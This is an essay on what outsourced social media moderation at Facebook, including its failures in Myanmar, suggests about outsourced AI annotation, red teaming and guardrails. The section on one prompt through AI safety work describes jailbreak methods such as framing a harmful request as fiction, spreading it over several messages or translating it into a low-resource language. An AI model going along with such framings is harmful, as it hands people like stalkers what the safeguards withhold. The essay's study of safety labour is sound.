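# What outsourced social media moderation teaches about outsourced AI safety work

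## How outsourced moderation and outsourced AI safety work are organised

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, images or videos break a platform's rules, and removing or limiting those that do. Large social media platforms buy most of this work from vendors, outside firms that hire and manage the moderators. The platform is the client, which pays the vendor and sets the rules. AI companies have since built a similar arrangement, paying vendors to label harmful text, attack AI models to find faults, and build filters that block unsafe answers. Whether the record of outsourced moderation predicts the results of outsourced AI safety work depends in part on how closely the two kinds of work resemble each other at each step.

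Most of the detailed evidence on moderation concerns Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, traces Facebook's use of vendors to about 2010. Until then, a team of a dozen employees had worked from a single page of rules. User reports soon exceeded what staff could handle. Dave Willner, a member of that early team, remembers the move to vendors as a business decision about cost and flexibility. By 2020, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and vendors employed the vast majority of them.

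### One post through a moderation operation

Meta's software scans posts as they go up, removes clear violations and passes harder cases to people. In the European Union, software made about 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which counts advertisements and Marketplace listings separately. Software made over 99% of removals for spam, but people made most of the removals in categories where meaning depends more on context, with software accounting for 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement.

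If the post needs human review, software puts it in a queue, a list of items awaiting a decision. Silver, then Facebook's vice president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that each report goes to a team according to its language or the type of violation, so a Tagalog speaker in some time zone should be available to review this one at any hour. Reviewing nudity rarely requires a particular language, and in 2025 Meta had about 4,600 reviewers who handled such material from anywhere. Meta ranks the items in its queues by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a report can wait a long time behind more urgent ones.

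Language coverage is how well a safety system, human or automatic, works in each language its users speak, and it depends largely on staffing these queues. Meta's review teams covered over 80 languages in 2025. Gaps are hardest to fill in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for building automatic tools, so software cannot easily replace a missing moderator.

The moderator then opens the post and decides whether it breaks the rules and, if so, which one. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes this work at a Phoenix site that the vendor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Removing a post correctly but for the wrong reason counted as an error there. Moderators worked from the public standards, longer internal guidelines, a 15,000-word supplement called "Known Questions", and near-daily updates on an internal feed. These rules left them little room for their own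 judgement. Moderators had to leave up "Autistic people should be sterilized" because autism was not a protected characteristic, though they would have removed the same sentence about men. Six current and former workers told Newton that they had made mistakes because the feed showed them an outdated instruction first. Those errors came from Facebook's own software, so employing the same moderators directly would not by itself have prevented them.

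To audit accuracy, Facebook drew a random 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions every week. A quality auditor at Cognizant judged them again, and Facebook employees rechecked some of the auditor's judgements. The resulting score measured agreement, which can differ from accuracy. One moderator pointed out to Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct.

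Newton gives the target at Phoenix as 95%, and Barrett gives Facebook's general goal as 98%. In a sample of 50 decisions, three marked wrong are enough to drop a moderator below 95%. With a sample that small, a moderator who agrees with the auditors 95% of the time in the long run would typically see their weekly score move by about three percentage points either way by chance. Moderators could and did contest the marks. One former Cognizant worker in Tampa estimated to Barrett that he got two-thirds of his "errors" overturned. If that is roughly right, his scores before appeal reflected the quality of the auditing as much as the quality of his work.

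When a post fits no rule, moderators are supposed to refer it to the client. Silver wrote that review teams could escalate reports to specialists and to the staff who write the policies. Yet every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying it. Cognizant filled gaps in the rules itself, as when the rules did not mention erotic asphyxiation and a team leader decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. This fault does look like a product of outsourcing, since it seems to come from a supplier's worry about its customer.

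Limited capacity can also stop a case from reaching a second reviewer. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, records a case in which Meta removed a news outlet's post and sent it to a channel for further checks, where nobody reviewed it. Meta attributed this to "the capacity allocated to the market" and to the post's priority score, which was lower than those of other posts in the queue.

### Service targets, secrecy and subcontracting

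A service target is a measurable level of speed, volume or accuracy that the contract obliges the vendor to meet. Vendors pursue volume partly by managing handling time, the average time a moderator spends on one item. Accounts differ on whether Facebook imposed quotas. Silver wrote that reviewers did not have to review a set number of posts and should take the time they needed. Christopher Gray, who moderated for the vendor CPL in Dublin, told Barrett that his team leaders set daily plans of 600 to 800 items, with 30 to 60 seconds for each.

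Both accounts could be true, because a contract can fix hours and leave the vendor to work out the rest. The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing* (2020) quotes emails in which managers at Accenture, another vendor, told staff that a new contract with Facebook set a standard of 6.3 hours a day "actively in production". The previous figure for the affected teams, some of which reviewed child abuse material, was 5.5 hours. Facebook said it had not raised its guidance on production hours for any partner, and Accenture said Facebook had not told it to make a change. At 45 seconds an item, the middle of Gray's range, 6.3 hours comes to about 500 decisions a day, so an hours standard can act as a quota even if no one calls it that.

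Targets differ widely between sites, even within one vendor. Valera Zaicev, another CPL moderator, had a target of 60 to 80 items a day while he worked in Facebook's own Dublin building, where he reviewed material from the former Soviet republics that needed careful reading. After CPL moved him to its own building, the target rose to 350, and he says that quality fell. He also lost daily contact with the Facebook employees who knew the region, so the higher target may not fully explain the decline. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that many moderators thought their targets were attainable, while others called them unsustainable and several had lost their jobs for missing them.

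The Phoenix moderators had also signed non-disclosure agreements that forbade them to discuss the work or even to acknowledge Facebook as the client. These agreements protect moderators from users angry about a decision and keep users' personal information private, but they also protect the vendor and the client from criticism. Moderators told Newton that they felt pressure not to discuss the emotional toll of the work even with their families.

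Secrecy also affects the quality of the evidence. Facebook turned down Barrett's requests to visit a moderation site, so he relied on former moderators, several of whom were suing or considering it. Newton was allowed to visit the Phoenix site, where five workers who had volunteered to speak described a safe and supportive workplace while their boss sat beside them. Neither group is a representative sample of the workforce.

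Subcontracting divides control of the work between the client, which writes the rules and the contract, and the vendor, which hires, schedules and dismisses the workers. Arun Chandra, who oversaw outsourced review at Facebook, told Barrett that "we don't drive the day-to-day activities of the reviewers". Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, argue that some companies escape accountability because this division leaves it unclear who must maintain decent conditions. In April 2025 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Meta and TikTok still generally used intermediaries.

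### One prompt through AI safety work

The work that AI companies buy falls into three overlapping kinds. Annotation is labelling, ranking or writing examples from which a model or filter learns. Red teaming is trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output so that developers can fix the fault. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it classes as unsafe. The part of all this work that people do can be called "AI safety labour".

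A prompt might ask how to track a former partner's phone without her knowledge. It may come from a log of real conversations, or an annotator may write it because the client wants more examples about stalking. An annotator then uses the client's written categories to label whether the prompt is harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how severe that harm is, much as a moderator picks which rule applies to a post. The same annotator may also write an example of a good answer, or rank several of the AI's answers from best to worst.

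Developers can use those judgements to change the model itself. A common method is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers annotators would prefer. The reward model then scores many new answers that no person reads, and training pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. Developers can also use the labels to train a guardrail, which scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful, and block everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests from stalkers, but also more from parents who want to find a child's lost phone.

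Red teamers then attack the trained model. They might present a harmful request as a scene in a novel, spread it over several innocent-looking messages, or translate it into a language with little training data. When an attack works, they record it, and developers can add it to the next round of training. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, much of this happens before release. Developers now also use AI models for part of the writing, labelling and attacking.

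Moderation has included work of this kind for years. The Accenture emails of 2020 mention a "Ground Truth" team, which labelled data to help train Facebook's moderation algorithms. Before Meta lets a new classifier act on posts, it logs what the classifier would have done and has human reviewers check the results.

Outsourced moderation increasingly overlaps with outsourced AI safety work, even as moderation itself shrinks. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement during the next few years and that it would rely less on vendors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over roughly half of human review requests. Meta trained these models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly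 relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Meta says that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Meta employees quoted in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) say that the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. Both claims could be true, because an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

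### The kinds of vendor

Staffed outsourcing firms employ their workers, run the offices and sell the client a managed service. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names one such firm, Accenture, as a supplier of Meta's human moderators. These firms can move between moderation and AI safety work. Sama's Kenyan workers moderated Facebook and also labelled harmful text for OpenAI. Sama says in its *Ethical AI* that moderation made up less than 4% of its business and that its last moderation contract ended in March 2023.

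Gig platforms offer tasks online to independent contractors, who usually work from home. Du and Okolo cite an investigation of one such platform, Remotasks, which found that Kenyan labellers did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms.

Markets for credentialed experts recruit people whose training the client cannot easily find elsewhere. Mercor, for example, hires specialists in fields from medicine to law to literature and counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed that attackers had breached its systems through a widely used piece of open-source software. Unconfirmed reports said the breach may have exposed clients' datasets and details of their secret projects. A moderation vendor mostly holds users' private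 data, whereas a vendor like Mercor may also hold information about how a client builds its models.

Specialist testing firms attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran a public contest in 2025 in which outsiders competed for prizes by making AI agents break their rules. Other companies sell ready-made guardrails, including Lakera, a Swiss firm that the security company Check Point agreed to buy in September 2025. A business that buys ready-made guardrails usually has no dealings with the annotators whose labels were used to build them, and little chance to inspect those labels.

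### Where the two kinds of work differ

When a moderator wrongly removes a post, the mistake affects that post, and its author can appeal. A wrong label in training data has no such author to complain, and its effects appear later, in the model's answers to other people's questions. Scattered mistakes by many annotators tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but if most annotators make the same mistake, the model learns it as if it were the rule. This can happen when an instruction is ambiguous or when nobody on the team knows a dialect's slang. Who the vendor recruits and how clearly the client writes its instructions may therefore matter more than any one annotator's care.

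Moderators' decisions also spread, so the difference is one of degree. Meta says it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Its matching software removes identical and near-identical copies of material already on a list of violations, so one mistaken entry could take down many posts.

Moderators and red teamers also encounter harmful material differently. A moderator views what other people have made, and much of it is dull. A policy manager at Phoenix told Newton that most reported posts were "very mild". A red teamer assigned to stalking has to invent the request, work out what answer would help a stalker, and try again when the model refuses. In an essay comparing red teaming with moderation, Tarleton Gillespie and colleagues treat this work as a labour question as well as a technical one.

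Pay and bargaining power vary far more in AI safety work than in moderation. A Phoenix moderator earned $28,800 a year when the median Facebook employee earned $240,000, and the saving was plainly one attraction of outsourcing. A physician who grades medical answers has other well-paid work available, so a vendor has to match that pay, and the client is buying scarce expertise as much as cheap labour. The harms that low pay caused in moderation need not recur among such experts, but they could easily recur among gig workers who label text for a few dollars a day. The Phoenix moderators at least knew which platform they were moderating, while these gig workers, according to Du and Okolo, frequently do not know which systems their work will train.

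## Theoretical arguments about what outsourcing does to safety work

A client that buys moderation or annotation from a vendor could instead hire the same people directly. Economists have long studied this choice in prisons, schools and sales teams, and two papers from the 1990s supply most of the theory that applies to safety work. Scholars of moderation have added arguments about whose values the work serves, how much status it has within the client organization, and how it affects workers. There are also good arguments for using vendors.

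### Cost cuts that a contract cannot rule out

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask when a government should run a service with its own employees and when it should pay a private firm to do it. They assume that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list in advance every situation that will arise and what the provider should do about it. If a contract could cover everything, the two arrangements would give the same result. They differ in who decides what to do in situations the contract doesn't cover. For example, a contractor who controls a prison can hire cheaper guards without the government's permission, while a warden employed by the government needs it.

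In the model, one manager runs the service and divides effort between two kinds of change. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Effort *i* improves quality, which adds *β(i)* after expenses. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, and neither kind of change breaches the contract. Both parties to the contract can see changes in quality, but neither could prove them in court, so they cannot write them into the contract. They bargain over any change that needs both parties' agreement and split the gain equally.

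Ideally, the manager would cut costs until one more unit of effort saved one unit of money after subtracting the lost quality, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. The contractor continues until *c′(e) = 1*, because the contractor keeps the saving and the government bears the lost quality. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, since half of any gain goes to the government. An employee takes the lost quality into account, because the government will not approve a cut that does more harm than good. But employees have weaker incentives both to cut costs and to improve quality. They get at most half of the gain, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry out their idea. In the model, their share is *λ/2*, where *λ* is 1 for an irreplaceable employee and 0 for a fully replaceable one.

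As an invented example, suppose a moderation site could save $100,000 by dropping its specialists in local slang, at a cost of $80,000 in lost quality and $50,000 of the manager's effort. The change is wasteful, but a vendor would make it because the vendor would gain $50,000. A manager employed by the client would not, because she would receive at most half of the remaining $20,000. Now suppose that better training would bring a net benefit of $120,000 for another $50,000 of effort. The vendor would provide it, because negotiating a higher price would bring in $60,000. An employee with a *λ* of 0.5 would receive only $30,000, so she would not. Outsourcing therefore produces a total net gain of $40,000, even with the bad cut. If the training were worth only $90,000, the vendor would skip it too, and the in-house site would do better because it would have avoided the cut.

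The theory therefore supports outsourcing in some cases and not in others. Hart and colleagues favour contractors when cost cuts do little harm to quality, or when there is little to cut and employees have weak incentives. They favour employees when the harm from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings, provided that quality improvements matter little or employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do. In the model, contractors always cost less, but their quality can be higher or lower. The paper favours contractors for rubbish collection, and also for weapons, because a government can test a weapon against a written specification. It favours employees for foreign policy, because the government keeps changing what it wants and would have to renegotiate with a contractor each time.

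Safety work includes tasks of all these kinds. Checking pictures for nudity is fairly close to rubbish collection. A guardrail is a little like a weapon, since the client can test it before paying. Judging threats in a regional dialect is more like guarding a prison, where much depends on who the contractor hires and how well it trains them.

Two of the assumptions fit safety work badly. The first is that the client cares about everyone the service affects. A platform or AI company bears only part of the harm its mistakes do to users, so it may accept a damaging cost cut whether a vendor or its own manager proposes it. Hart and colleagues note that an unmotivated politician would write poor contracts and fail to supervise them. A client with little demand for safety is in much the same position, and moving the work in-house would not make it care more.

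The second assumption is that the client can see quality fall. If nobody on the client's staff reads a language, the client can't tell when moderation in that language gets worse. It also wouldn't know to refuse a harmful cut proposed by its own manager. Contractors may also hide problems. Hart and colleagues cite an official inquiry into ESMOR, which ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. The inquiry found that the company had told guards not to share information with government officials on the premises. Cognizant's reluctance to let moderators ask Facebook questions looks like a milder case.

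Later critics have also disputed the idea that government managers have weak incentives simply because they are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes the weak incentives to the managers' lack of control, which makes it rational for a government to be softer about their budgets. Under either explanation, employees have less reason to innovate than contractors do.

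### Effort goes where the measurement is

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, and the employer can pay a bonus only on what it measures. They also assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

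If the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all, the paper's formula for the best bonus rate is *B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)*. *B₁* and *B₂* are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If a unit of speed is worth 10 to the client, a unit of careful reading is worth 15, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of careful reading, the best bonus for speed is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. That is a quarter of what it would be if only speed mattered. If each unit of speed displaced a whole unit of careful reading, the client should penalise speed. Where the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

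Their theory also bears on whether to hire staff or a contractor, meaning someone who owns the asset that the work builds up, such as customers' goodwill. Contractors already have a reason to look after the asset, so they need strong rewards for current output as well. Employees have no such stake, and a fixed wage leaves them willing to divide their time as the employer asks. Contracting works better when results are easy to measure. The paper cites research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff when each person's sales were hard to measure.

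A moderation vendor is partly like a contractor and partly like an employee. It faces strong targets for current output, as a contractor would, but its client owns the asset that careful moderation builds, which is users' trust in the platform. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise against this combination. A vendor that wants its contract renewed has some stake in quality, but mainly in the quality that its client can see.

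One remedy in the paper is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A client could pay by volume for spam and by the hour for threats in dialect. The paper acknowledges that this would not separate speed from care within a single decision. Hiring the moderators directly would not do so either if the client gave them the same quotas.

### A 98% target and a neglected language

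Suppose a contract requires 98% accuracy across all audited decisions. The vendor makes 200,000 decisions, 99.5% of them in well-staffed languages and 0.5% in one language it has neglected.

| Languages | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Against a 98% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-staffed | 199,000 | 196,015 | 98.5% | Pass |
| Neglected | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | Fail |
| All together | 200,000 | 196,415 | 98.2% | Pass |

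The vendor passes, and would still barely pass if its moderators got every decision in the neglected language wrong. Raising accuracy in that language to 98% would add 580 correct decisions and lift the overall score by 0.29 percentage points. Improving accuracy in the well-staffed languages by 0.29 points would raise the score by the same amount, and would probably cost less than recruiting a new team. Because the vendor already passes, it has no contractual reason to do either.

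If each language has its own 98% target, the vendor misses one target by 58 points. It must then hire people who know that language, accept the penalty or ask the client for more money. Asking for more money is useful in itself, because the client learns what coverage costs and has to decide whether to pay for it.

The audit would have to change too. A random check of 2,000 decisions would include only about ten in the neglected language. A separate sample of 100 decisions in that language would reveal 40% accuracy, but the client would need several hundred to tell 96% from 98% with any confidence. The auditors must also know the language, or they will miss the same things as the moderators. An accuracy target would still count failing to remove a call for violence the same as wrongly deleting a joke.

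An in-house team with a single overall target could hide the same failure, so the problem is the measurement. Outsourcing makes this more likely, because a client that does not manage the work relies more on numbers. A high target also does not guarantee good decisions. According to Barrett, Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten, although the company's general accuracy goal for its moderation sites was 98%. The two figures may count errors differently.

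### Is red teaming repeating moderation's history?

Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh argue that AI companies risk repeating the mistakes of content moderation when they do red teaming. Their essay proposes questions that computer scientists and social scientists should study together. It draws on earlier research, mostly about moderation, and reports no new empirical study.

Their first concern is whose values determine which outputs count as harmful. Companies decide this largely out of public view, each according to its own priorities. They think many red teams focus too much on speculative existential risks and too little on present harms such as bias. People who expect more from AI systems will reject that judgement about priorities, but the more general point, that red teams find only what someone has told them to look for, does not depend on it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*,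 based on 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, supports this point by showing that the datasets determine the scope of a model's evaluation.

The essay describes a mixed workforce of employees, outsourced workers, volunteers and ordinary users who click "thumbs down". It warns that companies may rely unfairly on employees from minorities for perspectives that other staff lack. It predicts that outsourcing will bring the same weak protections and insecure jobs as in social media moderation. It also questions whether automation will remove the need for people, and warns that talk of automation could make the remaining workers easier to overlook.

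The essay also raises a risk to wellbeing besides exposure to disturbing material. A red teamer may have to think like a trafficker or a harasser, which the essay suggests can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethics. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, also ties this risk to playing the attacker. Counselling may go unused where workers fear for their jobs or have signed non-disclosure agreements, so the essay criticises organisers who treat unused therapists as evidence that an event was safe.

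The analogy is most convincing where the working arrangements are the same, as when a vendor pays gig workers to write abusive prompts. It is weaker for well-paid specialists who choose their own targets. The essay also does not separate the effects of outsourcing from the effects of the task itself. An employee who role-plays a trafficker all day may suffer as much as a contractor doing the same work.

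### Barrett's case for bringing moderation in-house

Barrett argues that outsourcing made moderation marginal inside the platforms. Tom Phillips, a former Google executive, told him that Silicon Valley's engineering and marketing culture had no place for such "nitty-gritty" work. Del Harvey of Twitter said that nobody writes long articles about what successful moderation prevented. Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that outsourcing a vital function gave companies "plausible deniability".

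Barrett attributes three problems to this low status: too little attention to countries at risk of violence, such as Myanmar, poor psychological care, and chaotic workplaces that lead to worse decisions. He writes that the psychological harm comes from the work itself and could affect full employees too, but that outsourced sites tend to lack the care moderators need.

Barrett recommends that platforms gradually hire moderators as employees, with suitable pay and benefits, and base many of them in or near the countries whose posts they review. He also wants Facebook to double its moderators to 30,000, and each platform to appoint a senior official to oversee the work. He thinks Facebook's 2019 profit of $18.5 billion could cover the cost. Early in the pandemic, Zuckerberg sent outsourced moderators home and gave some of the most sensitive material to full-time staff, which Barrett sees as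 a possible pilot for moderating in-house.

It is hard to tell from this evidence how much outsourcing itself contributed. Phillips's remark suggests that moderation already had low status, in which case outsourcing may be as much a result of that status as a cause of it. Barrett's proposals would also change several things at once. If moderation improved after a platform doubled its workforce, raised pay and ended outsourcing, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

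### The case for vendors

Arun Chandra of Facebook told Barrett that outsourcing gave the company people fluent in dozens of languages in nearly every time zone. He said vendors could also reassign them quickly, as they did when political turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran brought more reports of hate speech. Barrett replies that Facebook could employ people around the world directly. Barrett's argument is stronger for permanent needs than for brief ones. An AI company that wants forty hours of a toxicologist's time, or a few hundred test prompts in Wolof, has little reason to create a permanent job.

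Outside testers can also be more independent than employees. An employee who reports a serious fault just before a launch may delay a colleague's product and damage their own career, while an outsider has less to lose. But a vendor that needs the client's next order also has a reason to please it. Outsiders are most independent when they have many clients and a contract that lets them publish their findings and pays the same fee whatever they find.

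*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that red teams should examine the organisation that builds a model as well as the model's answers. Outsiders need more than the ability to prompt the model to do this. Employees have the necessary access but may not feel free to report what they find.

In a separate paper, Shleifer argues that competition, reputation and the possibility of non-profit suppliers all strengthen the case for private provision. Competition works better when buyers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues expect it to work well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on care. The buyer of a ready-made guardrail can at least test it, while a chatbot's users do not know who labelled its training data.

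AI companies also have commercial reasons to want reliable models, because their customers can leave. Commercial pressure has worked on moderation. Barrett recounts that in 2013 Facebook insisted that jokes about raping women did not break its rules, then removed them after large companies threatened to withdraw their advertising. But those advertisers could read the posts, and Facebook needed their money. Similar pressure should protect medical answers for paying hospitals better than safety filters in a language that brings in little revenue.

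### What each argument predicts for AI safety work

Most of the predictions below are inferences, since the economists wrote about other industries and Barrett wrote about moderation.

| Argument | Annotation | Red teaming | Guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hart and colleagues: vendors cut what the contract leaves open | Vendors save on recruitment and training, and labels that need judgement get worse | Vendors reuse known attacks unless the client pays for new ones | Quality holds up where clients can test it and falls where they cannot |
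| Holmstrom and Milgrom: effort follows measurement | Annotators label quickly and rush the difficult examples | Testers collect many easy successes and few serious ones | Developers improve benchmark scores and neglect languages outside the benchmark |
| Gillespie and colleagues: red teaming repeats moderation's history | Labels reflect the client's idea of harm | Testers miss harms outside that idea, and some suffer distress | Filters inherit the same omissions |
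| Barrett: outsourced work becomes marginal | Annotators notice bad instructions but cannot get them changed | Findings reach people with little power to delay a launch | Less profitable countries wait longest for good coverage |
| The case for vendors | Native speakers and specialists label better than the client's staff could | Outsiders find and report faults that employees miss or keep quiet about | Specialist firms learn from many clients and improve faster |

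Several of these arguments predict that a vendor will produce poor labels, so poor labels alone would not show which argument is right. A better test would give a vendor and an in-house team the same budget, instructions and targets. If Hart and colleagues have found the main problem, the vendor should do worse than the in-house team on whatever the instructions leave out. If the targets cause the problem, both teams should neglect the same unmeasured work. If the client has little demand for safety, neither team should improve much until the client pays for more of it.

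## Investigations of Myanmar and Ethiopia

Nobody seems to have compared a vendor with an in-house team moderating a country in crisis on the same budget. The next best evidence comes from places where moderation failed before or during mass violence, and much of it concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 an armed group of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, attacked security posts. Myanmar's security forces then attacked the whole Rohingya population. They killed thousands of people and burned hundreds of villages, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Hateful posts about the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years, and a vendor employed some of the few moderators who could read them.

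### How many moderators could read Burmese

Most of the staffing figures come from *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation. It draws on messages Facebook employees sent in a private chat group and on interviews with more than half a dozen former moderators of Southeast Asian content.

In 2014 Facebook had one moderator who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and there were about four by the end of that year. They worked in Dublin and in Manila, where Accenture ran an outsourced operation code-named Project Honey Badger. By 2016 Accenture had persuaded Facebook to move the project to Kuala Lumpur, where Burmese speakers were easier to recruit. Reuters found that about 60 people there were reviewing posts from Myanmar in June 2018, as part of a project that covered many Asian countries. Facebook's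 own operation in Dublin had three full-time Burmese speakers in April 2018.

| Date | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking moderators | Users per moderator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2014 | Over 1 million | 1 | Over 1 million |
| Late 2015 | 7.3 million | About 4 | About 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | 18 million | About 63 | About 286,000 |
| November 2018 | 20 million | 99 | About 202,000 |

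The 2014 user figure is a rough minimum from the Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), in which local digital rights activists recall their dealings with the company. They give 7.5 million users for 2015, which hardly changes the ratio. Meta has never published the number of moderators during the killings of 2017, and it told Amnesty that it could not discuss the period before 2017 because of litigation.

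Victoire Rio, one of the activists who had warned Facebook, pointed out in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* that the global average was one moderator for every 115,000 users. Even after the 2018 hiring, Myanmar had little more than half the average number of moderators per user. This measure is crude because it ignores how much people post and report.

Amnesty International, citing *An Ugly Truth* by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, says that Meta had only five Burmese speakers for the whole country in April 2018, two months before Reuters counted about 60. The sources most likely counted different people. Five is close to the three whom Reuters found at Facebook's own operation in Dublin, while the 60 worked for Accenture or temporary staffing agencies. Fast hiring could explain some of the gap, but Facebook told US senators that June that it had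 added "dozens" of Burmese-language moderators over two years, which suggests that they didn't nearly all arrive in two months.

Facebook's public statements made the difference hard to see. In *Update on Myanmar*, Su (2018) wrote for the company that "we had over 60 Myanmar language experts" and did not mention a vendor. Reuters asked how many Burmese speakers Facebook had worldwide. A Facebook official declined to give a number and said it was "impossible to know", which, if true, means the company did not know its own language coverage.

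### Why hateful posts stayed up

At first, the people in Manila who reviewed posts from Myanmar spoke English but not Burmese. One of them told Reuters that when they came across possible hate speech, they would reply "I don't know the language" and leave the client to solve the problem. The vendor's staff were open about what they couldn't do, but the client had only one or two Burmese speakers of its own who could review the posts.

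Software could do little to help, partly because of the way phones in Myanmar stored text. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the global standard for which number means which character. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a different system called Zawgyi. Zawgyi allows several ways to type a Burmese word where Unicode gives one, so a filter looking for a slur could miss it in another form. Zawgyi also could not handle minority languages such as Shan and Mon at all, and its users could not properly read Facebook's help pages or reporting instructions when these were in Unicode. *Integrating autoconversion*, an account by Facebook's engineers, adds that a single standard would let moderators review a post without knowing how its author's phone had encoded it.

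Because its software was weak, Facebook depended on users to report posts, and few did. Su blamed the reporting tools, the fonts and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. The Myanmar activists add that reporting often achieved nothing. By the end of 2014 they had helped Facebook translate its reporting tool into Burmese, but Facebook had almost nobody to read the reports. Its system often closed reports that no one had reviewed and told users that the posts did not break the rules.

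Another fault lasted until mid-2020. A user who opened a photo and pressed "report post" reported only the picture, so a threat in the caption under a photo of a smiling victim never reached a moderator. The activists say they had been asking Facebook to look into mishandled reports since 2014, and they estimate that the fault affected hundreds of thousands of reports worldwide. Facebook's own designers made this mistake, and fixing it would have cost very little.

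Moderators decided quickly on the reports that reached them. Former moderators told Reuters that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that they were trained to leave a post up if in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quota, as it has said elsewhere.

Local groups tried to alert Facebook to dangerous posts in Myanmar. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the Myanmar organisation MIDO, briefed Facebook executives at a conference in Baku. She and her colleagues later asked by email how to get dangerous posts reviewed, but received no answer. In July 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. The government temporarily blocked the site. In 2015 Matt Schissler and David Madden, who both worked with the local groups, each went to Facebook's headquarters in California to warn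 its staff. When an employee asked Schissler whether a genocide against the Rohingya was possible, he said yes. Mia Garlick, a Facebook policy director who attended Madden's talk, later told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

By 2016 Facebook relied almost entirely on these groups to find the most dangerous posts, though they had no contract and received no pay for the work. "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us," one interviewee said in BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned. The groups sent links by email, Messenger, WhatsApp or Skype. Facebook usually dealt with the copy they had sent and left other copies online, although people in Myanmar mostly shared posts by copying and pasting them. The groups sent most of their warnings in the evening, and these waited longest because Facebook managed Myanmar from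 Australia, where it was already night. In June 2017 a Facebook manager advised the groups to also use the ordinary reporting tool, saying that Facebook reviewed those reports within six hours on average. The groups' own data later showed a median of about 48 hours, counting only reports that had been reviewed.

Some of their warnings failed because of Facebook's rules. Facebook decided that posts calling on Buddhist nationalists to pick up bamboo sticks and attack a Muslim conference were not a credible threat of violence. It also left up false claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques, because its policy was to show false information to fewer people, not to remove it. More Burmese-speaking moderators would not have changed either decision. One of BSR's interviewees thought the rules were "mostly fine" and the enforcement poor, but the interviews took place in 2018, when Facebook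 was already tightening its rule on false information that could lead to violence.

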